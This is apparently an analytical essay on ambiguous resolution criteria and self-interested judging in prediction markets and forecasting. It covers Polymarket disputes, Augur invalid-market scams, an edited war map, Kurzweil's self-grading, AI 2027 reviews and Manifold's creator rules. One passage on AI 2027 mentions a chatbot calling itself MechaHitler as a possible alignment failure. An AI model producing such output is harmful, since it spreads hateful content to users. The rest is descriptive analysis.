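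The most surprising result is that markets with at least one clause for an unusual case, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. Among markets with such clauses, those that covered more contingencies had lower odds. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest that question authors add a clause when they expect trouble. If so, the clause is a sign that the question was already risky, and removing it would make matters worse. That seems right, but the data can't establish it, because authors choose the topic, the wording and the clauses together. An experiment that varied the wording at random would provide much stronger evidence.

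These patterns help a platform decide which contracts to check before trading opens, but they are much less useful for predicting whether a particular market will be disputed. Mahrous and Di Pietro's statistical model ranked a randomly chosen disputed market above an undisputed one 78% of the time. But a reviewer who read the riskiest 5% of contracts would find about one disputed market for every 59 contracts read, and would miss nearly three-quarters of all disputes.

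Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested whether language models could predict disputes from only a contract's rules and relevant dates. They found 558 disputed events among 140,582 on Polymarket, a rate of about 0.4%. They used nine of these and three undisputed events as examples in the prompt, and ran four models on the other 549 disputed events mixed with 549 undisputed ones. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and identified about a third of the disputes. GPT-4o scored 40%.

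According to both studies, nobody can reliably predict disputes from the contract alone, but their explanations differ. Wen and colleagues conclude that clear wording plays no decisive role and that disputes come mainly from changing facts, conflicting reports and slow official confirmation. However, they inferred these causes from the models' failure to predict disputes and didn't measure them, and four models with twelve examples may have missed patterns in the wording.

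The headline figures also measure different things. On an evenly balanced set like Wen and colleagues', a model that ranks as well as Mahrous and Di Pietro's would typically be right about 70% of the time, well above 57%. But their model was trained on far more disputes and was given each market's topic, source type and launch date, so its advantage may have little to do with wording. The matched comparison is better evidence that wording matters, and it shows a modest effect. Both explanations could well be true: an unclear contract is more likely to cause a dispute, but usually only if something unexpected happens.

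### Whether traders can live with 5%

While the Venezuelan market was in dispute, forecasters argued online about how much ambiguity is acceptable in prediction markets, using 5% of markets as a rough figure. One side thought this was tolerable because plenty of ordinary transactions go wrong about that often and traders can allow for the risk in what they pay. They argued that someone with bets in 10,000 markets might see 500 resolve strangely, but would gain from some and lose from others, so most of the effect would cancel out.

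This argument assumes that strange resolutions are unrelated to one another and don't favour anyone. That assumption fails when the resolver has a stake in the outcome, and the biased rulings then add up over many markets instead of cancelling out.

The other side was more concerned with what the public could learn from prices. They imagined a security that usually tracks Google's share price but has a 5% chance of tracking the number of hairs on its chief executive's head. Traders could agree on a price for it, but if that price fell by 10%, an observer wouldn't know whether Google had received bad news or its chief executive had lost hair.

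This objection succeeds only if traders' views about the irrelevant part change enough to move the price. By the earlier pricing formula, a 5% chance of an ambiguous outcome limits that movement to five points, which is a modest error for an event with a 60% chance but a large one for an event with a 1% chance. If the resolver is equally likely to rule either way on an ambiguous outcome, the price of the unlikely event becomes 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 3.45%, more than three times its true probability. An honest forecaster who bets against the event is then mostly betting on how the resolver will rule.

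An average of 5% can also hide markets where ambiguity is nearly certain. After the Venezuelan council and the opposition had each announced a winner, Maduro's price mostly reflected guesses about the ruling. An average of 5% seems tolerable if the ambiguity is spread over many markets, but not if it falls mainly on the contested political questions that the public most wants answered. Disputes are concentrated in large markets, which suggests that the second case is closer to the truth.

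Annulling a market does not remove the problem. It is fair enough to somebody who bought shares in that one market and held them, but a trader who hedged a bet in one market with an opposite bet in another can lose heavily if a resolver annuls only the market with the winning bet.

One experienced user in the argument had the impression, without a count to support it, that questions about AI benchmarks were considerably worse than average on both Manifold and Metaculus. Most of them, the user said, don't specify whether a model may search the web, or whether it may attempt a task many times and submit its most common answer. Either can change a score enough to change the resolution. The user also thought it would be easy to halve the rate of ambiguous AI questions but hard to get it down to 5%.

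Gu and colleagues found an ambiguous criterion while testing their trading program on Kalshi in the spring of 2026. A market on the month's top AI model would resolve Yes if a particular version of Claude was "the top-ranked AI model" at 10 a.m. on 30 April. The rule didn't name a leaderboard, and plausible leaderboards can have different top models on the same day. The researchers excluded the market because the outcome depended on which ranking the operator chose. One of them works for Kalshi's research arm, so the criticism came partly from an insider. Later versions of the contract name the LM Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes.

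### Ambiguity written for profit

Some question authors on Augur, a prediction market that ran on the Ethereum blockchain, appear to have written flawed questions on purpose. Anyone could create a market there, and holders of a token called REP could overrule the first reported outcome or declare the market invalid. *Augur* (2015), the platform's white paper, defines a market as invalid when none of the listed answers is correct or when the wording is ambiguous or subjective. An invalid market paid the same amount for a share in every answer, however unlikely that answer had been, instead of returning people's money.

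The best-known case was a market on the price of Ethereum's currency, ether, at the end of March 2019. Traders could choose between less than $100, $100 to $1,000, and more than $1,000. The details specified the price at the end of 31 March in Universal Time, but the market expired about six hours earlier, as The Next Web (2019) and others noticed before it closed. That mismatch gave token holders a reason to declare the market invalid, in which case every share would pay a third of its full value.

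The cryptocurrency exchange Binance described how an author could exploit this. The author would create the flawed market and trade with themselves to make it look busy, then offer shares in the most likely answer at a price that seemed like a bargain but was more than a third of the full value.

A share that pays $1 if ether ends the month between $100 and $1,000 seems like an excellent deal to a newcomer at 60 cents, but it pays only 33 cents if token holders declare the market invalid. In that case, the buyer loses 27 cents and the seller gains the same amount. If the market stands and ether ends in that range, the seller loses 40 cents. Selling is therefore profitable on average when the chance of an invalid ruling is above 60%, and the author can raise that chance by making a flaw in the question more obvious to token holders than to buyers.

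An author did have to deposit a bond, which they lost if the market was invalid. But the bond didn't increase with the amount bet, so a popular market could bring in far more than it cost. The author of the March market had also arranged to report the outcome first, with a stake worth little more than $5. In the earlier model of a false answer, this is a penalty L that stays the same as the number of shares q grows.

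The technique was already some months old. An earlier market from the same account covered ether's price "at the end of September 2018" but closed on 3 September. Joey Krug, one of Augur's core developers, told the magazine BreakerMag that the practice wasn't widespread and that a single repeat offender was behind these markets (*Core Developer Says Augur's Working on a Fix for Invalid Market Scam*). That person claimed to have promoted the markets and then exposed them, which would make the motive harder to judge.

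A challenge based on a question's literal wording can also fail. Augur hosted a market on which party would control the US House of Representatives after the 2018 midterm elections, with more than $2 million in volume. The Democrats won in November, but the market's end date fell in December, before the new members took their seats. According to Binance, some traders sold shares in a Democratic win, hoping that a strictly literal ruling would favour the Republicans, who still held the House. The market resolved in favour of the Democrats.

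### Pressure on the source

Clear criteria don't protect a question if somebody can change what the source reports. In November 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Russia would capture a road junction in Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine. The source was a map from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data, reproduces the full rules. The market would resolve Yes if any part of the junction appeared in red on the map by the end of 15 November, even if Russia later retreated.

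404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reported that somebody edited the map to show a Russian advance shortly before the market resolved. Holders of Yes shares were paid, and by the next morning the advance was gone from the map. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) called the change "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologised to readers. It placed the edit on the night of 15–16 November, some hours later than 404 Media did. The institute now adds a note to the map while staff are working on it and another when the day's version is final.

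Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reported that people had bet $1.3 million on the fate of the town and that some could make returns of up to 33,000%. Soon afterwards, the institute removed a researcher's name from its website, and a source told the magazine that the institute had fired him. Nobody has publicly shown that he held a bet or worked with someone who did. In this case the effect on the outcome is well documented but the stake is only suspected, which is the reverse of the usual difficulty with conflicts of interest.

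The rules also said that temporary errors in the map "will not be considered", so a resolver who had waited a day could have answered No. The edit was profitable because the resolution came so quickly. A delay between the deadline and the payout would have done very little harm to honest traders.

Bettors can also threaten the people who report the news. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for the Times of Israel, wrote that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem without hurting anyone. Strangers then asked him to say that it had been a fragment of an interceptor missile. Fox News reported that $14 million had been staked on a Polymarket bet about the war. Some of the messages turned into death threats, which Fabian (2026) described in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*. "You have 90 minutes left to update the lie," read one message reviewed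 by the Washington Post, whose report The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried. Neither Fabian nor ISW had agreed to settle bets, and ISW strongly objects to the use of its maps for gambling, according to Responsible Statecraft.

An automatic price feed removes the reporter and the resolver's discretion, but traders can sometimes move the price. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes research on about 16,000 Polymarket contracts that each settled on bitcoin's price after five minutes. The researchers found bursts of buying or selling on a large cryptocurrency exchange in the final seconds, followed by sharp reversals. A trader with a big enough position in the contract can accept a small loss on the bitcoin to win the bet. Mahrous and Di Pietro note that the pattern is absent from the fifteen-minute version, so contract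 length may matter as much as the choice of source.

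## Forecasters who grade their own predictions

In the simplest kind of self-resolution, one person makes predictions and later marks them right or wrong. The forecaster's stake is mostly reputation, although the students in the mock lawsuit favored their own side with much less to lose. These cases offer the most direct test for bias, because other people can grade the same predictions and compare the results.

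### Kurzweil's marks for 2009

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and technology writer, predicted what life would be like in 2009 in a chapter of his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for that year. He marked 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, and combined the first two groups to claim 86% accuracy. The number of predictions depends on how he divides the text. In another count, reproduced in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he listed 108 predictions from the same book and marked 102 (94%) correct or essentially correct.

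Kurzweil explains each of his marks, so readers can see where he used discretion. He marked "Most portable computers do not have keyboards" correct because he counted music players and cameras as portable computers. But to argue that people mainly use portable computers, he cited sales of laptops, which have keyboards. He also gave himself full marks for predicting that computers would commonly be part of clothing and jewelry, citing a range of clothes with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets.

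Two of Kurzweil's marks are hard to reconcile. The chapter predicts twice, under computers and under education, that people will create most text by speaking. He marked the first prediction partially correct and the second wrong, although he conceded both times that speech did not yet account for most text. The first also includes claims about keyboards and accuracy, which might justify some credit.

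Some of Kurzweil's marks also involve his own businesses. He predicted that young children would routinely use software that reads aloud to them, and he marked the prediction correct, citing two products from companies he had started. Those products show that the software existed, but not that children routinely used it.

Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it was likely to come true within a year or two. He argues that he made his predictions by decade, and that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. He takes the same view of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer will pass the Turing test (passing for human in conversation) by 2029. If a computer first passes in 2033, Kapor wins under the rules they negotiated, but Kurzweil would still call his vision of the future essentially correct. One critic replied that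 when everybody expects a technology to arrive eventually, getting the date right is the only impressive part of a ten-year forecast.

### The same chapter, graded by others

Stuart Armstrong, who researches predictions about AI, divided the chapter into 63 paragraphs and graded ten of them, chosen at random, before reading Kurzweil's own grades. In *Kurzweil's predictions*, he judged five at least weakly true and four at least weakly false, and could not classify the other. One reader scored the same ten at only 10–20% because that reader required every part of a paragraph to be right, whereas Armstrong gave credit if most of it was. Another reader, who graded them before looking at Armstrong's answers, gave four out of ten.

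Five of the ten paragraphs can be matched with marks in Kurzweil's essay.

| Prediction | Kurzweil | Armstrong | First reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless links are replacing cables between devices | Correct | Weakly true | False |
| People create most text by speaking | Partially correct | False | False |
| Spoken interfaces with animated characters are everywhere | Partially correct | Weakly true | False |
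| Computers are central to education | Correct | True | Weakly true |
| Students have their own tablets and use them by voice and stylus | One each of correct, essentially correct, partially correct and wrong | Weakly false | False |

Armstrong's marks are somewhat lower than Kurzweil's, but the reader's are lower than Armstrong's by at least as much. How the text is divided can also change the results. In the last row, Armstrong counted one paragraph as a failure, while Kurzweil split it into four predictions and got two successes.

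Armstrong calculated from his ten marks that there was about a 1% chance that Kurzweil's true accuracy was as high as 86%, assuming all accuracy rates were equally likely beforehand. Changing two doubtful marks in Kurzweil's favour raised that to about 6%. But the calculation accounts only for luck in which paragraphs Armstrong drew. It assumes his marks were correct, and the table suggests that the choice of grader matters a great deal.

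For a larger test, Armstrong split the chapter into 172 statements and recruited graders on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, and on a Reddit forum about the future. According to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), 18 people volunteered and nine submitted assessments. They rated the statements in random order as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. One person graded all 172 statements and another graded only ten. Together, the nine made 531 assessments.

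These volunteers judged 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, as Armstrong reported in *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013). Giving each volunteer equal weight changed these figures very little. A separate group on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points, could choose which statements to grade. They judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

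The volunteers didn't use Kurzweil's list of 147 predictions, so the difference between 86% and 42% can't be used as a measure of bias. Splitting a paragraph into separate predictions can raise or lower a forecaster's score. If three claims depend on a fourth that is false, a grader who separates them records four failures instead of one. But one volunteer described a case where splitting helped Kurzweil. The volunteer marked as false the claim that intelligent roads were in use and as true the claim that local roads were still mostly conventional, which gave Kurzweil half marks for a forecast that had failed.

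A rough calculation suggests that the different lists explain only part of the gap. If the volunteers' list were Kurzweil's own plus 25 false statements, his 127 successes would be 74% of the total, still far above 42%. The real lists differ in more complicated ways, so this is only an indication.

The grading instructions explain some of the remaining difference in scores. Armstrong told his graders not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt when a statement was ambiguous, and to ask whether somebody in 1999 could have profited from believing it. Kurzweil generally accepted any reading that made a prediction true. Leniency about dates explains less of the difference, because Armstrong also allowed two extra years, and Kurzweil would still have scored 78% without his 12 "essentially correct" predictions.

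The volunteers weren't perfectly neutral either. Commenters suggested that they might not know how widespread some technologies had become, and proposed showing them Kurzweil's arguments to see whether their marks changed. Another suggestion was to use graders who didn't know whose predictions they were reading, and to give some of them the opposite of each statement. If people accepted both a statement and its opposite too readily, the two rates of agreement would add up to more than 100%. The exercise shows that outsiders consistently graded Kurzweil lower than he graded himself, but without such checks it doesn't show how much of the gap came from his stake and how much from his definitions.

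The choice of which predictions to grade can matter even more. Dan Luu, a blogger who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, graded the Kurzweil predictions listed on Wikipedia and found 7% accurate. That list covers more than the chapter on 2009, so the figure is little use for checking Kurzweil's marks for that chapter.

Armstrong later organised a similar exercise for Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019, using 105 statements. Of 46 volunteers, 34 returned their answers. They judged about half the statements false, 15% weakly false, and 24% true or weakly true. Armstrong did not compare these results with any marks by Kurzweil, but they show how far outsiders agree. With the five answers numbered from 1 to 5, the standard deviation for a typical statement was 0.97. It would be 0 if everyone agreed and about 1.4 if the answers were spread evenly. The graders all agreed on only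 five statements, calling them false, and most of those were about virtual reality. Some others were hard to understand, and a reader of *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* asked "What is Kurzweil talking about?" after quoting one about employees' learning.

### Almost right

Kurzweil's defence of his late predictions is common. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts whose forecasts had failed often said they had been almost right, or only the timing was off. Experts were much less willing to say that a correct forecast had almost been wrong.

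That asymmetry is more revealing than the excuses, because some forecasts do fail narrowly. A fair grader who gives credit for near misses should also deduct some for narrow successes. Kurzweil's scale has a category for predictions that were a year or two late but none for those that only just came true. He wrote that nobody could buy a translating telephone in June 2009, but that by December translation apps were among the most popular on several kinds of phone. If the apps had arrived a few months later, that prediction would have been late too.

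### A bet won too early

A forecaster who bets on a prediction has an opponent with a reason to object to a generous reading of the result. In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI would soon learn to draw complicated scenes correctly, as he recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. They agreed to give the best available image model five prompts on 1 June 2025 and generate ten pictures for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one picture showed the scene "correct in every particular". If the two disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

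The prompts combined details that models tended to mix up. They described a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, a cat in a top hat, a raven with a key in its mouth, and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. Some models would not draw people, so robots could take their place.

Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won because he thought Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge, a company that evaluates AI output, asked his professional data labellers to judge the pictures. They accepted only the cat. The llama had no clear bell on its tail, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, the building didn't look much like a cathedral, and the ball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim.

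"Correct in every particular" doesn't specify how recognisable each particular has to be. Allowing robots added ambiguity, because the terms didn't define what makes a robot a farmer. "Red" has no sharp boundary with orange. Alexander could therefore accept three pictures without contradicting anything he had written, although the phrase as a whole favours the labellers. He also claimed success early, assuming that passing before the fixed test date in the terms would settle the matter. That is reasonable if models only improve, and the premature claim might not have changed who eventually got the $100, but it would have left a public record that AI had passed the test in 2022.

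Chen's team tried again in January 2024, to resolve a forecasting question about whether AI had won the bet by the end of 2023. They accepted two of the five prompts. Traders on prediction markets had given a 62% chance that Chen would accept enough, and some were furious. That December, Alexander thought that another version of Imagen had got three right, but he couldn't reach Chen and let the bet continue. In June 2025, ChatGPT 4o got all five right on the first try, by Alexander's count, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Gwern accepted the ball as red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint, which was another generous reading of "red", but Alexander needed only three prompts and would have won without it.

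### AI forecasters who mark their own work

Several AI forecasters publish regular reviews of their own predictions. The AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first months of the scenario with what happened. For each numerical prediction, the forecasters calculated a pace, where 1 means that progress was as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

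The forecasters could have reported a more flattering figure, since averaging all 15 predictions equally gave 75% and the median was 84%. But seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so they averaged by category instead and explained the choice in a footnote. They also reported clear misses, such as the scenario's prediction that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.

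One prediction, about how long a coding task AI could complete, shows the difficulty of grading by what an author meant. The forecasters had published a graph that contained an error. The project reported that progress was at 1.04 times the pace their model implied, which was what they intended to predict, but only 0.66 times the pace on the graph, which was what readers saw.

The forecasters had more discretion over the scenario's descriptions of events, most of which they judged on pace. They had written that coding agents would take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. They did not see an especially large amount of this, but considered the "spirit of the prediction" correct because people were using agents more autonomously. They had also predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as some chatbot outbursts of 2023 and 2024. They listed a chatbot calling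 itself MechaHitler as a possible counterexample, but left the question open. A footnote in the scenario had excluded behaviour that users prompted, and users had partly prompted this case. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong objected that nobody can grade claims about whether a model is "aligned" until something goes badly wrong.

Later in the year, the project raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and, with them, the SWE-bench miss. Dropping them makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it means the rise from 65% is not purely due to faster progress. The worst miss was on a survey measure of public attention to AI. The forecasters wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much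 more prominent than a year before. This is close to Tetlock's "almost right", except that they still called the miss their biggest error.

Outside graders have not been harsher. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) put progress about one month behind the scenario in autumn 2025. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by someone unconnected to the project, follows 53 predictions and rated 27 of them confirmed, ahead or on track. It marked only four "behind", although its creator conceded that most predictions about AI's abilities were running late. It rated another 13 "emerging", a label that may include some delayed predictions. The tracker also uses the project's own review as a reference point, so the two are not fully independent, and a count of predictions on track doesn't measure the same thing as an average pace. Still, these reviews show no sign of a gap as large as the one between Kurzweil and his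 graders.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, also records many failures. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it made between 2018 and 2025, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. A low score doesn't prove that the grading was fair, since the forecasts may have been difficult, but it does show that the report publishes its failures.

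Forecasters who grade themselves can also be too quick to mark themselves wrong. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a forecaster who predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After many news reports about AI proving theorems, the forecaster decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but then found the case more ambiguous.

### When outsiders can correct the marks

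The best argument for self-grading is that authors know what they meant. When the blog Second Thoughts criticised the 65% figure, Kokotajlo pointed out that it had quoted a remark about a different scenario he had written in 2021. The blog also cited a pace of 17% for AI's speed-up of AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that this figure was so low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of the starting point. The critic added two corrections and regretted not contacting them first.

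An author's explanation is most useful when others can check it. Anyone could look up the 2021 scenario, and the project's review had already mentioned the lower starting estimate. Kurzweil's explanation of the keyboard prediction can also be partly checked, because the original passage describes devices that make phone calls and give directions. This description supports counting smartphones, but not every camera. Armstrong took the stricter view that a published prediction is an act of communication and the author is to blame if the words don't convey the intended meaning.

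Self-grading also takes few resources, and often nobody else will do it. Half of Armstrong's first volunteers delivered nothing, and Alexander had no grader after Chen stopped replying. A forecaster who publishes every prediction with a grade and the reason for it makes grading easier for any outsider who takes on the work.

But publishing reasons isn't enough to get a mark changed. Alexander and Kurzweil both explained their claims in public, and readers objected to both. Alexander backed down under agreed terms. He had fixed the prompts and the pass mark in advance, everybody could see the pictures, and his opponent could appeal to a named judge. Kurzweil defended his readings against early critics, and there was no rule for who should decide between them. According to Luu, others kept repeating the 86% figure, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who called it "stunning".

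Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, and temperament may have played a part. Alexander, for example, accepted the verdict of Chen's labellers even though the terms named Gwern as the judge. Outsiders can also correct individual marks more easily than choices about which predictions to count. Readers could see that a ball was orange, but they can judge the AI Futures Project's choice of average only because the project published the alternatives.

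## Authors who resolve their own markets: Manifold

Nobody lost money when Kurzweil marked his own predictions generously. On Manifold, when a ruling is generous, everyone who bet the other way loses mana and so has a reason to check it. But the person who makes the ruling may also have bet on the market.

### A market from creation to resolution

Suppose a user creates a market on whether a city will open a new tram line by 30 June. No editor has to approve the question. In 2023, new markets opened at 50%, and a creator who worked on the tram line and knew the project was behind schedule could have bought No shares near that price before anyone else noticed the question.

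Manifold welcomed this kind of trading. In the *Community FAQ* he compiled in 2022, Isaac King, an active user, wrote that the whole point of a prediction market is to uncover hidden information. He said creators could bet in their own markets, but warned that people would be wary of anyone who put all their money on the correct answer just before closing. Trades made since June 2022 are public, so other users can check whether a creator has a position.

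In May, a trader asks whether a test run with passengers would count as opening the line. Manifold expects creators to clarify criteria that are too vague or that events have made unworkable, and not to exploit technicalities in their own markets. Traders can also profit from a clarification. In the comments on a LessWrong post, *ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, one trader described betting on a guess about what the resolver thinks, asking the resolver, and betting again when the reply arrives. Manifold notifies the asker of the reply, which gives them a small head start.

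Trading stops when the market closes. The creator can move the closing date or reopen a closed market until they resolve it. They resolve it to Yes, No or a percentage, and Manifold then pays the winners.

Creators also earn mana from popular markets, however they resolve them. In Manifold's early days, they received a commission after resolving a market, at one point 4% of traders' profits. Under later guidelines, they earned 5 mana for each of the first 50 traders and 1 mana for each additional trader, so a market with 100 traders earned them 300 mana. A creator holding 300 Yes shares would gain the same amount by falsely resolving a market to Yes. If nobody reversed that resolution, the creator would make a net gain unless they lost at least one future market of that size as a result.

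### Why Manifold lets creators rule

Grugett attributes much of Manifold's success to letting people ask anything without a moderator's approval. He accepts that some creators make mistakes or act in bad faith, but thinks letting creators judge their own markets "largely works". His advice to traders who disagree with a ruling is to "vote with your feet" and stop betting in that creator's markets.

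Scott Alexander, who gave Manifold's founders an early grant, had asked people at other companies why they didn't let users write questions freely. According to *Manifold Markets*, an archive of passages from his blog, they didn't want employees to spend time researching questions about people's dating lives and angering somebody whichever way they ruled. Manifold avoids most of this work by having each question's creator resolve it.

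The same policy allows questions that only the creator can answer. When Manifold was new, a commenter gave the example of a market on whether its creator would enjoy a trip to Miami. A dishonest creator could bet through a second account and then report whichever answer won the bet. Nobody could check the answer, so suspicions would build up only after many markets. Manifold's team replied that personal questions attract less trading, which makes fraud less profitable, and that people who ask them may want an honest forecast. Both points are reasonable, but they give traders no way to identify the creators who do cheat.

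Avoiding bad creators works best when creators have a long record that they want to protect. It does little about a creator's first market or about someone who opens a new account after cheating. In the earlier incentive model, the expected penalty L is large for an established creator and close to zero for a newcomer.

### Reputation, moderators and outside judges

In July 2023, Manifold added reviews, which let traders rate how a creator resolved a market. Newcomers can read these, along with comments and past rulings, before betting. Reviews are less useful for personal questions, where the reviewers don't know the right answer.

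Manifold's moderators can mark a market as unranked if only the creator or close friends can know the answer, as with "Will I eat pizza tonight?" An unranked market doesn't count towards Manifold's competitive leagues, and under the rules of April 2026 traders can't borrow against their shares in it. A personal market can stay ranked if the creator doesn't trade in it, gives friends no inside advantage, and describes at the start what concrete evidence they will provide. So Manifold treats a creator's bet as a problem when outsiders can't check the answer, but it only withholds ranking and doesn't ban the bet.

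Moderators can also change a ruling. Manifold has given them detailed instructions, which distinguish between obvious and debatable errors.

| Situation | Moderators' response |
|---|---|
| Everyone agrees that the ruling contradicts the criteria | Correct it and warn the creator |
| The ruling seems wrong but is "defensible, even if poorly" | Comment, but leave it to the creator |
| The creator ruled too early, but the answer is at least 90% likely to be right | Ask the creator to undo it; leave it if they refuse |
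| The creator gains a lot from an ambiguous ruling | The first time, give a warning and the benefit of the doubt, unless fraud is very obvious |
| The creator does this again, or commits fraud | Annul the market if it is ambiguous, or correct it if there is a right answer; report the creator for a possible fine or ban |

These instructions protect traders well against plainly false answers, but much less against self-serving readings of unclear criteria, where the research on role-induced bias suggests the danger is greatest. Creators also get the benefit of the doubt regardless of how much they have bet, so a creator with one very large position might need it only once to profit.

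If a market's creator has disappeared and the answer is unclear, three moderators must all agree on an interpretation. Otherwise they annul the market. This rule keeps the creator's stake out of the decision, but it applies only when the creator is inactive.

This work depends partly on volunteers. One of them, SirCryptomind, asked for money in *Remote Moderation*, where he said he spent an average of 280 hours a month on Manifold. A reviewer credited him with resolving "many hundreds" of markets during one end-of-year rush. The median valuation of his work was $400. Neither he nor the reviewers counted how many rulings moderators had reversed.

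A creator can avoid the conflict by asking someone who hasn't bet on the market to resolve it, as Alexander and Vitor did when they named Gwern to judge their bet about AI images. Some Manifold users have done this informally. Manifold's staff discussed adding the option to the site in 2023, but in April 2026 the company's FAQ still described only creators and moderators as resolvers. Naming a judge helps most if the creator does it before trading starts. Otherwise, a creator who has already bet can choose a judge whose views they know.

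### How the rules changed

In 2022, King said that "Nothing" would happen if a creator resolved a market incorrectly. He compared Manifold's freedom to that of a Twitter poll and advised people not to bet with creators they didn't trust. In an older version of its FAQ, Manifold said that it would intervene only in exceptional circumstances and that it tried not to punish creators for annulling markets.

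Annulment gave creators a good way to cheat, because they could bet on their own market and get their money back if they were going to lose. In *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a user called dreev imagines someone who creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and puts all their money on Yes. The creator wins if aliens land, and if none do, points out that the question never specified extraterrestrial aliens, encourages an argument about it, and proposes refunding everyone as the fairest solution.

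Under Dreev's test, an annulment is fair if the problem with the question was equally likely to arise whichever way the event turned out. Even an honest creator can fail this test. Suppose somebody asks whether they would be happy with a virtual-reality headset, and promises to annul the market if the forecast persuades them not to buy one. A trader who puts the chance at 10% has little reason to bet No. If the low price stops the purchase, the trader gets only a refund. If others push the price back up and the buyer loves the headset, the trader loses money. The price ends up too high because pessimists don't bet.

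In May 2024, Manifold announced that creators would lose the power to annul markets in most cases. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), the company was struggling to grow and planned to offer cash prizes through a legal arrangement for sweepstakes. In *Why pivot*, Manifold told users that cash prizes meant treating mana as a liability. This made annulment expensive. If a trader bought Yes shares at 20 cents, sold them at 80 and cashed out the gain before the creator annulled the market, Manifold would have to recover the money from an empty account.

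Some users objected because they had already promised to annul markets under certain conditions. Manifold suggested that they list every combination as a separate answer so they wouldn't have to annul anything. For the headset, these would include "buys it and is happy" and "buys it and is unhappy". If traders price the two at 30% and 20%, the chance of being happy after buying is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20) = 60%.

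In March 2025, Manifold told its investors that it had closed the sweepstakes and returned to play money, partly because US rules had changed. Cashing out was no longer a concern, but Manifold kept the restriction on annulment, and its April 2026 FAQ warns creators not to design markets that rely on annulment.

Creators also kept the right to resolve markets they had bet on. One user created a market on whether creators would keep that right until 15 March 2025, and Accrue's *Markets by Harrison Nathan* lists it as resolved, with a figure of 99%. A year later, Manifold was still advising people to bet Yes on their own goals.

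Creators can still resolve a market to a percentage, which leaves part of the old loophole open. Dreev recommends this as a fairer alternative when an event has only partly happened, and it often is. But a creator who holds 300 Yes shares in a market that should resolve No can resolve it to 40% and collect 120 mana. If they paid 0.4 mana a share, an annulment would have returned the same amount. Manifold asks creators to have a good justification for choosing a percentage, but a moderator would find it harder to prove that 40% is wrong than to prove that Yes is wrong.

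### Three markets with interested creators

In 2023, King created "Whales vs. Minnows", a market that would resolve Yes if its traders held at least 10,000 Yes shares for every person who held No shares. A few rich bettors could win by buying enough Yes shares, and their opponents could win by recruiting more people to hold No shares. King bet heavily and controlled when the market closed, but still lost roughly three million mana, or about $30,000 at the exchange rate of the time.

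King could influence the outcome by choosing when to close the market, since the numbers could change from one minute to the next. He also had inside information, because he knew his own plans. But he had very little room for bias in the ruling, since anyone could count the shares and their holders. The case shows that a creator with a very large stake and considerable power does not always profit. It is weaker evidence of what creators do when they can choose between two readings of a question, because King had no such choice.

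Another market from 2023 was on whether Nonlinear, a nonprofit in the effective altruism movement, would win if it brought a lawsuit. The creator, who was also the judge, held Yes shares. One potential trader refused to bet for that reason and told the judge to be more open about it. The judge replied that Manifold encouraged creators to take part, and that the company could easily ban the practice or display a warning if it disapproved. The judge had also revised the criteria several times, and said each change had made a Yes less likely.

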